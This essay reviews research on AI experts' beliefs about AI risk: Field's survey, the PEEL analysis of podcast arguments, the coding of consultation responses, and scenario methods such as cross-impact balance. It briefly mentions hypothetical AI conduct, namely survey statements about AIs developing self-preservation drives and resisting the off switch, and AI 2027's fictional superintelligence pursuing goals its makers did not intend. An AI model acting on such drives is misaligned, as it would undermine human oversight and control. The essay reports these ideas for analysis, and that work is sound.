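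Field used a language model to extract the main objections to AI safety work from 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates conducted with AI experts. He turned the nine most common objections into statements, which participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement (shortened) | All: agree | Safety researchers: mean | Academics: mean | Industry: mean |
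|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| 2. Some AIs may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| 3. Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| 5. Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| 6. We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
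| 7. Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| 8. Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field then drew a network, linking two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. Statements 4, 5 and 6 formed one group, which he called the view of AI as a "controllable tool". People who agreed with them tended to want AGI sooner. Those who wanted AGI soon rated statement 6, about the off switch, 3.4 on average, while those who wanted nobody ever to build it rated it 1.8. Statements 7 and 9 formed the view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent", and people who held this view tended to want more caution.

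Field concludes that two distinct worldviews exist among AI experts, but his data support a weaker claim, because the clusters contain statements and nobody sorted the experts themselves. Since 77 per cent agreed with statement 9 and 43 per cent with statement 5, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both, although the two statements belong to different "views". Someone can consistently think the risks are overstated and still want researchers to monitor them. Statement 2, on the welfare of AIs, hardly correlated with anything, and the network includes only the statements with the strongest links. A correlation of 0.25 is also modest, since one answer then accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other.

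The spread of the answers does not suggest two opposed groups. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, would have been 2 if half the experts had answered 1 and half 5, and about 1.4 if equal numbers had chosen each of the five points. Field's figures run from 1.03 to 1.32. There could still be a milder split between people who answered 2 and people who answered 4, but only an analysis of individual respondents could show that.

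The answers divide more sharply by profession, but this rests on very few people. Academics and industry staff differ by less than half a point on every statement, while safety researchers differ much more from both on most statements. Field reports that 9.3 per cent of participants were safety researchers, which would be ten out of 111. But his percentages for the professions fit 86 people, giving 57 academics, 14 in industry, eight safety researchers and seven others, and every average in the safety column is a multiple of one seventh. So the column probably describes seven people, most of them from one fellowship. Changing one or two answers would not close the gap on statement 5, but seven people are too few to show whether other safety researchers, at companies or in other countries, think as they do.

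### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field also asked people how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. Nearly everyone knew the basics of machine learning, but 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term means that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The figure for "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, was 58 per cent. Field's abstract gives a figure of 21 per cent for instrumental convergence, which is the share who knew it well or fairly well, not the share who had heard of it, as the abstract suggests.

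People who knew the AI safety terms were more worried. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AIs off, against 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. The correlations are small, though, such as −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that risks are overstated. Some of the effect also comes from the seven safety researchers, who know these terms because of their work. Their average of 1.29 on the off-switch statement means that none of them can have agreed with it. If all seven were among the 20 to 26 people familiar with scalable oversight, the share agreeing among the others was a little over 20 per cent. That is still about half of the 41 per cent, but it is based on only three or four people who agreed.

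Researchers' beliefs could also affect which terms they know. A researcher who finds the idea of AI taking over absurd has little reason to read papers about it, while a worried one will read many. Or colleagues could influence both, since a doctoral student in a safety group picks up the worries and the vocabulary together. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Statement 7 describes something close to instrumental convergence in plain words, and 51 per cent agreed with it.

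The reading test bears on this question because it gave people some of what they had missed. After rating the statements, each participant read one randomly assigned text and rated them again. The texts were:

- an excerpt on the dangers of misaligned AI by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook;
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy's warning about new technologies in general;
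- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future;
- a WIRED article on blocking the malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction and served as the control.

Readers found Russell the most convincing. Their answers moved slightly towards concern on statements 5 and 9, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the alarming texts did no better than the WIRED article. Field takes this as a sign that the worldviews are robust. That may be right, but only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the test could have detected only a fairly large shift. People who rate the same statements twice within minutes may also repeat themselves to seem consistent. And people unfamiliar with a whole field learn little about it from reading for under five minutes, so the result doesn't refute Field's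 explanation. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 89 people at a Harvard event raised their average estimate of the risk from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, but they had chosen to attend and started out far more worried than most.

### Do other surveys find the same two views?

No other survey has repeated Field's questions, but several test parts of his picture. The closest is a study in which experts and the public rated 71 short scenarios about AI. According to PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, the researchers grouped the scenarios by their ratings and got one cluster of supportive systems, such as health monitors, and another of autonomous systems that make political decisions or decide on warfare. These clusters resemble "tool" and "agent", but they again group items rather than people, so the same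 person can approve of a health monitor and fear a system that decides on warfare.

Studies that sort people usually find more than two groups. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, summarise a study of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, who grouped them by how they saw AI's risks and benefits:

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
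| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists sees both great risks and great benefits, a combination that neither of Field's views describes. Their answers may predate ChatGPT, because the study seems to have grown out of Bao (2022), *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation defended four months before ChatGPT's release. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 US adults by their answers to nine questions about the risks of AI and got four classes: Moderate Skeptics, Concerned Pragmatists, AI Ambivalent and Extreme Alarm. The number of groups depends partly on the questions and the method, so these four classes don't contradict the five groups of scientists,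 and neither result fits a population split in two.

O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and got 4,260 usable answers. Fifty-one per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and the rest took neither side. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent), but also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. In Field's network, worry is linked to wanting to slow down. Both results could be right, because the worried 5 per cent may not be the people who want faster development. But people who believe that AGI is coming do not all share the same views about risk and speed.

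Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most, only 3 per cent named existential risk, with the same share in universities and industry. This fits the small differences between academics and industry staff in Field's table. The other 97 per cent don't necessarily dismiss the risk, since each person was asked for only one worry. Nearly a quarter of the answers were about how people use AI, including malicious use, misuse and overuse. The researchers who gave these answers mostly seem to regard AI as a tool, and to worry about it for that reason. One of Field's participants likewise said the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Field's scheme links the "tool" view with low concern, and none of his nine statements gave people with that view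 a way to say what they feared.

Grouping people by belief also makes them look more certain than they are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI came from disagreement between them, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. Someone who gives one future a 40 per cent chance and another 60 per cent takes both seriously, and a single label hides that.

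"Tool" and "agent" work better as answers to the question of whether people will be able to control advanced AI than as names for two groups of experts. A scenario team can ask that question directly and ask separately who will own the systems and who will bear the costs. A Q study, in which 20 to 40 varied people rank 30 statements, would show which combinations of answers people hold, and a questionnaire to a larger sample would then show how common each combination is. Ministers and the heads of AI companies will rarely take part in such a study, but a team can extract their beliefs from their many speeches and testimony.

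## Finding beliefs in documents and recorded debates

A researcher's wording can push people towards an answer in a questionnaire, but not in speeches, testimony, interviews or consultation responses. A serious drawback of these sources is that an analyst cannot ask the speakers what they meant, so anything they took for granted is missing.

### Cognitive maps

In *Structure of decision*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1976) proposed drawing a decision maker's stated beliefs about a problem as a cognitive map. Each concept is a point, and each causal claim is an arrow from the cause to the effect. A plus sign on an arrow means that more of the cause leads to more of the effect, and a minus sign means that it leads to less.

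Suppose a minister argues that strict rules would slow the country's AI companies, that slower companies would leave the country dependent on foreign suppliers, and that this dependence would weaken national security. The map has four points in a row:

strict rules → (−) speed of domestic AI development → (−) dependence on foreign suppliers → (−) national security

Multiplying the signs along the path gives the overall effect. Three minuses make a minus, so on this map strict rules harm security. A colleague might add a second route, in which strict rules raise customers' trust (+), trust raises sales (+) and sales speed up domestic development (+). This route then passes through the same last two minuses, so its overall effect is positive. If one person believes in both routes, the signs alone don't show whether strict rules help or harm security. But the analyst has learned that the person's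 view must depend on which effect they think is stronger.

To draw a map from a speech, a coder notes each causal claim and merges different wordings of the same concept. This takes judgement, because "red tape" and "strict rules" may mean the same thing to one speaker and not to another. An analyst can then compare the maps of people who would never sit on the same panel, as researchers did with Kennedy's and Khrushchev's views on a nuclear test ban.

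Plain maps don't record emotions or definitions. Homer-Dixon (2014), in *Conceptual Structure of Social Disputes*, uses a variant that adds emotions, because feelings affect how people in a dispute perceive and decide. Coding by hand is also too slow for hundreds of interviews.

### The PEEL method

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) automates the work with large language models and records more than causal claims. Its method, PEEL ("Premise Extraction using an Ensemble of LLMs"), uses the reasoning chain as its unit, meaning a conclusion and the premises that support it. Each premise has one of five types.

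| Type | What it states | Example from a podcast guest |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | What a term covers | Controlling a superintelligence for good amounts to building a "perpetual safety machine" |
| Factual | What is or was the case | Countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Causal | What leads to what | Gradual development lets engineers add safeguards at each stage |
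| Evaluative | What is good or bad | If a change harms many people, it calls for emergency action even if the average person gains |

They applied PEEL to the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which Fridman interviews scientists, entrepreneurs and commentators, usually for two to three hours. The corpus runs from episode 1, in April 2018, to episode 493, in March 2026, with two episodes missing. The analysis has seven steps:

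1. The models reduce each transcript to a summary of what the guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. From the summary, they list the guest's conclusions and premises, label each premise by type, and record how the premises combine.
3. They add implicit premises, which the guest never stated but the argument needs. For example, one guest compared safe AI to software that stays free of bugs for a century. The models added the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
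4. They assign each conclusion to between one and three topics and label it optimistic, pessimistic or neutral on each.
5. Within a topic, they pair every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and ask whether one person could hold both. If so, the pair does not count as a disagreement.
6. For each remaining pair, they look for divergences, meaning premises that make incompatible claims about the same thing, and give each divergence one of the five types.
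7. They ask which divergences would disappear if the speakers settled another one. Those are derivative, and the rest are roots.

At each step two models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, work separately, and a third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares their answers and makes the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk from 364 guest appearances. Three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but did not state about a third of their causal premises, 40 per cent of their definitions and 42.5 per cent of their value judgements.

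### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The researchers illustrate the method with two computer scientists who appeared in separate episodes. Yann LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Roman Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. The models found 15 premises in LeCun's argument, eight in Yampolskiy's and seven divergences between them. They classed three of the seven as roots:

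- **Forecast:** LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving, modify themselves and come into contact with malevolent people.
- **Causal:** LeCun thinks people could use well-behaved AIs against rogue ones. Yampolskiy thinks an existential catastrophe would leave no second chance.
- **Factual:** LeCun says countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs. Yampolskiy's point about second chances conflicts with this too.

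The other four disagreements stem from different forecasts. For example, LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to perpetual motion. In the models, this dispute would disappear if the two men agreed on how AI will develop.

The three root disagreements may be only two, because LeCun disputes the same premise of Yampolskiy's in the second and third. The models labelled that premise factual, but it is close to true by definition, since an existential catastrophe is one from which humanity does not recover. Even so, the comparison gives a scenario team two questions that are much easier to use than "Is AI dangerous?". The team can ask whether AI will advance slowly enough for people to correct mistakes, and whether well-behaved systems could contain one that went wrong.

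### What divides the guests

Koçak and colleagues compared arguments on existential risk, jobs and AI's effects on human relationships, mainly companionship. Among pairs of arguments with opposed conclusions, 82 per cent of the 9,182 on existential risk were incompatible, compared with 37 per cent of the 2,358 on jobs and 26 per cent of the 1,030 on companionship. Optimists and pessimists about companionship are often talking about different things.

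This may be true even of the pair the paper uses to illustrate the companionship debate. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, said conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said AI's growing presence in human relationships is worrying because real human contact is better. The models classed these conclusions as incompatible, but one person could easily believe both.

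The researchers then asked which types of premise cause more than their share of disagreement. For each pair of arguments, they compared each type's share of the root divergences with its share of all the premises. If three of a pair's ten premises were causal, the baseline for causal roots would be 30 per cent. The table gives the average share of roots, with the baseline in brackets.

| Type of root | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
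|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

Causal beliefs and forecasts together make up about two-thirds of the roots of disagreement on existential risk and 86 per cent of those on jobs. Value judgements are a small part of both. Facts account for a much smaller share of the disagreement than of the premises.

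The paper describes companionship as the debate in which values and definitions play a distinctively larger role. They do make up a larger share of the roots in this debate, but guests also talk more about values when they discuss relationships, so the baseline is higher too. The share is 29.6 per cent against a baseline of 25.6 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 points below the baseline to 17 above it). Causal beliefs are still the largest source of disagreement in this debate.

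Facts were likely to fall below the baseline, because people build arguments on facts that nobody disputes, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion. Since the shares add up to 100 per cent, a shortfall in facts pushes up the others. Leaving out the factual row and recalculating roughly from the averages brings causal beliefs close to their baseline. They account for 50 per cent of the remaining roots on existential risk, against a baseline of 47 per cent, and for 41 per cent on jobs, against 44 per cent. Forecasts stay far above their baseline (32 against 17 per cent on existential risk, and 52 against 29 on jobs), and values stay far below theirs. So causal beliefs are a common source of disagreement partly because guests state so many of them, while forecasts cause much more disagreement than their number would suggest.

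### Do the speakers really agree on values?

Koçak and colleagues conclude that the disputes over existential risk and jobs are mainly about causes and forecasts, not about which outcomes are desirable. In reply to the objection that speakers leave their values unsaid, they note that PEEL reconstructs unstated premises, so implicit values can still show up as divergences, as they did in the companionship debate. They also cite a months-long collaboration between opposing experts, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that forecasts and causal models divided participants more than morals did.

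The first reply is weaker than it sounds. None of the 23 premises in LeCun's and Yampolskiy's arguments, stated or reconstructed, is evaluative. The paper notes that both men regard extinction as unacceptable, which is surely right, but they could still differ on how much risk is worth taking for the benefits of AI, or on which side should have to prove its case. PEEL cannot find disagreements about these questions because neither argument includes premises about them.

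However, scattered errors would not overturn the result. The models would have to have missed about five out of every six evaluative roots for value judgements to be as common as causes and forecasts combined on existential risk.

The choice of topic matters more. Whether AI could kill everyone is a question about causes and forecasts, while arguments about what to do also involve values. The OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that automation will eliminate jobs, but Altman saw no cause for concern and Dalio wanted an emergency plan. Two of their four root divergences were about values, including whether a change that is good on average justifies urgent action on behalf of the people it harms. The paper calls this a rare pair, but it did not run the comparison on regulation or the concentration of power, where such pairs would be most likely. The corpus has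 157 conclusions about regulation and 138 about the concentration of power.

Some disagreements do not fit any of the five types. The investor Marc Andreessen called the case for existential risk untestable, while the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described a specific sequence of events by which an AI could escape control. The models labelled their main disagreement factual. The researchers say the two men partly disagree about what counts as evidence, and accept that their scheme has no category for this.

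A single podcast is also a narrow source. The researchers chose it because the interviews are long, the guests hold varied views, and one interviewer presses them all for reasons and definitions. The researchers limit their claims to speakers in this corpus. However, Fridman picks his guests, and the conversations lean towards science and technology, where people naturally argue about mechanisms. Nobody in the corpus represents the clerks whose jobs are at stake. The method also pairs statements made years apart, such as Dalio's in episode 54 and Altman's in episode 367, and either speaker could have changed his mind since.

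To check the language models' work, the researchers had two doctoral students analyse 30 of the summaries themselves and then review what the models had extracted from them. Both students fully accepted 196 of the 200 reasoning chains, and they found nothing invented. In an earlier round, in November 2025, one or both had been only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. These figures cover only the extraction of arguments. The reviewers worked from the summaries, so they would not have noticed if a summary had left something out.

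The main conclusion depends on how disagreements are classified by type, but no human check of this kind covers that step. The paper instead reports how often the models agreed with each other. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found a given disagreement 74 per cent of the time, and when they did, they agreed on its type 85 per cent of the time. The figures for the other two debates are similar. This is decent agreement, but models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes, such as treating a dispute about values as a dispute about facts. A much better test would be to have people classify a few hundred disagreements without seeing the models' labels.

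When prominent technologists and commentators argue about whether AI threatens humanity or jobs, their stated disagreements are mostly about what will happen and why. This gives scenario writers good material for contrasting futures, but it does not show that the same people would agree on what governments should do.

### Coding consultation responses

Public consultations cover what governments should do, and they include views from more than podcast guests. Organisations answer the same question at about the same time, and the government usually publishes the answers. Lake looked for belief systems in these responses, as did an American study.

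Lake used fixed rules to classify sentences in position papers from the EU's 2020 consultation, because a language model needed too much computing power and would have been harder to check. Each rule looks for certain patterns of words and assigns the sentence to a theme, such as fundamental rights or regulatory burden. Demands get more weight than descriptions. On average, only about 9 per cent of the sentences in a paper matched a rule. Lake scored 326 papers by how much each emphasised each theme, and an algorithm then sorted them into six groups, a number Lake had set in advance.

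Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) wrote 43.5 per cent of the papers in the group most focused on rights, and business organisations wrote 14.5 per cent. Companies and business associations wrote about 70 per cent of the papers in the group most focused on workable compliance. The largest group dealt mainly with standards, certification and risk assessment, and its papers came from companies, universities, NGOs and public authorities.

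The scores measure how much a paper emphasizes a theme, not its position, so a paper that argues at length for strict liability may score much like one that argues at length against it. The rules also have to settle ambiguous cases. A sentence saying that documentation requirements hurt innovation without improving accountability could belong under innovation or accountability, but Lake puts it under a third theme, proportionality. A fixed rule makes this choice visible and consistent, though another researcher could reasonably choose differently. Lake also warns that the rules may miss positions that law firms and business associations express in precise legal wording.

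The White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan in February 2025 and published 10,068 of them. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, had a language model give each comment up to two labels from six worldviews: accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. In an initial test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the same type of organisation about 99 per cent of the time and the same worldview about 85 per cent of the time. The team used Gemini for the full set because it was cheaper. They also read 45 submissions closely, mostly from companies, industry associations and universities.

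Agreement between models is weak evidence that the categories are right. The instructions list "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, but they also tell the model to label a comment "National Security Hawk" if it stresses American leadership in international competition. The instructions therefore determine much of the boundary between these two worldviews.

None of the six worldviews fits people who reject AI. The model discarded 485 comments as unserious, off topic or too vague, including one that called AI a "huckster scam" with no place in America's future. Another 463 received only one valid label. Most of these commenters opposed the current direction of AI, often because they regarded the use of copyrighted work as theft, and some wanted development to stop. A scenario team that worked only from the six labels would probably overlook public opposition, which the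 ministry officials in the earlier example also left off their list of drivers. It makes sense to read the discarded and badly fitting responses before settling on the categories.

Carvão and colleagues call the comments a representative snapshot of American opinion. That claim is too strong, because people chose whether to write in. Their "civil society" category covers 97 per cent of the comments they kept. It includes private individuals, trade associations, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo alongside civil rights groups, so its totals are weak evidence of what any one of them believes.

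### Belief or interest

A consultation response is meant to influence the government, so its author has reason to choose whichever arguments will work. In the American responses, companies often asked for policies that suited their products. Meta, which at the time released its main models openly, argued that open models underpin American leadership and opposed export controls on them. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, wanted restrictions on the spread of powerful models. Amazon, which runs a "top secret" cloud service for the government, called for more investment in AI infrastructure for classified work.

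This does not prove that the companies were insincere. People who believe in open models may join or found companies that release them, and people who work at such companies may come to believe in openness. The documents cannot show whether the belief or the job came first. Lake's groups cut across types of organisation, but interests could still explain them, because two companies in the same industry can have opposite interests.

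Analysts can learn more about an organisation's beliefs from a position that has a downside for the organisation. Anthropic said that developers like itself should have to test their systems if there is evidence of critical risks to national security. This would cost the company money, although it might burden smaller rivals more. Analysts can also compare what an organisation tells a regulator with what it tells its investors, and check whether it kept its position after its business changed. Minutes of private meetings are often better evidence than public statements, because the speakers are trying to reach a decision with colleagues. One chapter in Axelrod's volume maps British deliberations of this kind. AI companies and governments rarely publish such records while a policy is still in dispute.

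The reason behind a company's position may not matter in a scenario set next year, because the company will lobby the same way regardless. It matters more over ten years. A chip maker that opposes export controls because it earns a lot abroad will probably stop objecting if it loses those sales, whereas one whose leaders believe open trade prevents wars may keep objecting.

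## How a set of beliefs produces a scenario

A ministry that has questioned its panel and read the documents knows which drivers people argue about and which beliefs tend to go together. To build scenarios from this, someone still has to decide which drivers will differ between scenarios, which combinations make sense, and how the world gets from today to each combination.

### Two axes, four stories

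Many workshops use a two-by-two grid. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes the routine: the team picks the two drivers it considers most uncertain and combines them into four themes. Suppose the officials choose the speed of AI progress and the strictness of regulation. They then write four stories: fast progress with strict rules, fast with light rules, slow with strict rules, and slow with light rules.

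A two-axis grid has no place for a third driver, such as whether people keep control of the systems. Whoever drafts the story about fast progress and light rules still has to assume something about control. An official who trusts the off switch will write about a boom, and one who doesn't will write about a disaster. Both stories fit the same corner of the grid, but the ministry will get only one of them, and nobody will have discussed the choice. Ten candidate drivers give 45 possible pairs of axes, each with a different set of stories. Teams also tend to judge uncertainty by how much their members disagree, so a belief that everyone shares is unlikely to become an axis.

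The grid also doesn't show that all four corners can happen, and teams often drop one or two by intuition. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's exercise, in which the two drivers are whether the oil cartel stays coordinated and whether the Middle East stays at peace. They write up two of the four outcomes and leave out the others because an analyst "would consider them less insightful". One of the omitted outcomes, a united cartel in a peaceful region, is the future that Shell's surprise-free scenario projected at the time, and Wack always included that scenario.

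### Scoring how drivers affect each other

Cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, handles more than two drivers and tests every combination of them. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, set out how it works:

1. The team lists its drivers and gives each one a few possible states, such as "fast" and "slow".
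2. It asks how far each state supports or hinders each state of every other driver, and scores the answer from −3 (strongly hinders) through 0 (no effect) to +3 (strongly supports).
3. It takes a combination with one state for each driver, and adds up the scores that every state receives from the other drivers' chosen states.
4. The combination is consistent if no driver has another state with a higher total than the one chosen. A tie counts as a pass.

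This invented example has three drivers, each with two states: growth in what AI systems can do (fast or slow), human control (keeping pace or falling behind) and rules (strict or light). To keep the arithmetic short, opposite states always get opposite scores, so if fast growth scores +2 for light rules, it scores −2 for strict rules. Each row shows how one state affects the others.

| | Fast | Slow | Keeping pace | Falling behind | Strict | Light |
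|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | | | +1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Slow growth | | | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Control keeping pace | +1 | −1 | | | −2 | +2 |
| Control falling behind | −1 | +1 | | | +1 | −1 |
| Strict rules | −2 | +2 | +1 | −1 | | |
| Light rules | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | | |

One possible combination is fast growth, control that keeps pace, and light rules. Fast growth gets +1 from control and +2 from light rules, for a total of +3, so slow growth would get −3. Control that keeps pace gets +1 from fast growth and 0 from light rules, for a total of +1. Light rules get +2 from fast growth and +2 from control, for a total of +4. Each state scores higher than its opposite, so the combination is consistent.

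Because of the mirror scores, a state passes whenever its total is zero or more. The next table gives the totals for all eight combinations, in the order growth, control, rules. Sheet A uses the scores above. Sheet B belongs to someone who disagrees with only one of them and thinks that fast growth favours control falling behind, by +2. Sheet C makes the same change and also has lost control favouring strict rules by +3 instead of +1. Consistent combinations are in bold.

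| Growth | Control | Rules | Sheet A | Sheet B | Sheet C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Keeping pace | Light | **+3, +1, +4** | +3, −2, +4 | +3, −2, +4 |
| Fast | Keeping pace | Strict | −1, +2, −4 | −1, −1, −4 | −1, −1, −4 |
| Fast | Falling behind | Light | +1, −1, +1 | **+1, +2, +1** | +1, +2, −1 |
| Fast | Falling behind | Strict | −3, −2, −1 | −3, +1, −1 | −3, +1, +1 |
| Slow | Keeping pace | Light | −3, +2, +3 | −3, +2, +3 | −3, +2, +3 |
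| Slow | Keeping pace | Strict | +1, +3, −3 | +1, +3, −3 | +1, +3, −3 |
| Slow | Falling behind | Light | −1, −2, 0 | −1, −2, 0 | −1, −2, −2 |
| Slow | Falling behind | Strict | +3, −3, 0 | +3, −3, 0 | +3, −3, +2 |

Sheet A has one consistent scenario, in which AI advances fast under light rules and people stay in control. Sheet B also has one, which is the same except that people lose control. Both scenarios were candidates for the same corner of the officials' grid, and the choice between them depends on a single score that differs between the sheets. If fast growth had no effect on control, both scenarios would be consistent.

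Sheet C's beliefs are clear, but they produce no consistent scenario. In the method Ross and Ross describe, every driver then moves to its best-supported state, and the team adds up the scores again. If the team starts with fast growth, lost control and light rules, governments tighten the rules. Growth then slows, control catches up, governments relax the rules, growth speeds up and control falls behind again. Six of the eight combinations belong to this loop. Someone who believes sheet C expects a cycle of alarm and complacency, which a set of fixed end states would not show.

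A combination that fails the check could still happen. In sheet A, the future many regulators would like (slow growth, control keeping pace, strict rules) fails only on rules, because the scorer thinks governments relax once things are under control. But aviation regulators have kept their standards. If control keeping pace favoured strict rules by +1, both this future and the original one would be consistent. Combinations that pass also need checking, since Ross and Ross warn that a consistent set of states can still make an incoherent story.

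Panels often agree on one score per cell or average their answers, which can hide disagreements that a scenario team needs to see. Suppose half the panel holds sheet A and half holds sheet B. In the averaged scores, fast growth favours control falling behind by 0.5, and the only consistent scenario is the one where people lose control. The optimists' scenario is lost, although half the panel believes in it. It is better to run the method separately for each group that the interviews or rankings found.

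Ross and Ross use 15 drivers with three states each, which requires 1,890 scores and produces over 14 million combinations. A computer can check the combinations easily, but few ministers would be willing to do that much scoring.

### Two accounts from the same month

Two works published in April 2025 each reflect a set of beliefs, though nobody wrote those beliefs down as numerical scores. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story, with dates, about the arrival of superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's draft to make it readable. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean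 unimportant.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. By mid-2027 it has automated most of that research and is progressing ten times as fast. It builds Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, while the United States and China race each other. By the end of the year there is a superintelligence whose goals differ from its makers' goals. The story has two endings, "Race" and "Slowdown", which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

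Kokotajlo and his co-writers called the story their "best guess", informed by extrapolated trends, war games and comments from experts. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, co-writer Eli Lifland said they wanted it to be as plausible as possible given its level of detail. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, the medians of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen for what they call strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. These were all later than in the story, so all three thought a slower timeline was more likely than not. Their medians have since moved again.

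Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome, without probabilities or a plot. In their account, AI is far more advanced than in 2025, and a growing share of human work consists of specifying tasks for AI systems and supervising them. They decline to look further ahead because they reject the idea of a sudden take-off. The difference in form follows from the beliefs, since a team that expects decades of adjustment lacks the reason to write month by month that a team expecting a turning point has.

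| Belief | *AI 2027* team | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Once AI does AI research, progress accelerates sharply | Automation of research grows gradually, and other bottlenecks remain |
| Adoption | Gradual at first, then very fast | Decades, as with electricity |
| Control | Solving alignment is essential, because other controls will fail | Many ordinary controls will do, if people limit the power AI systems get |
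| Policy | An international deal to slow down | Resilience, and no drastic measures |

Most of the plot of *AI 2027* depends on the belief that AI systems will do AI research and build better successors, which will work even faster. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project expects such a loop to start within two to ten years and to end in models capable enough to make arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect more of the same. They also doubt that more research means faster progress. They point to a study of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If that holds for AI, adding a million AI researchers could produce many more papers about the same few ideas.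 But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

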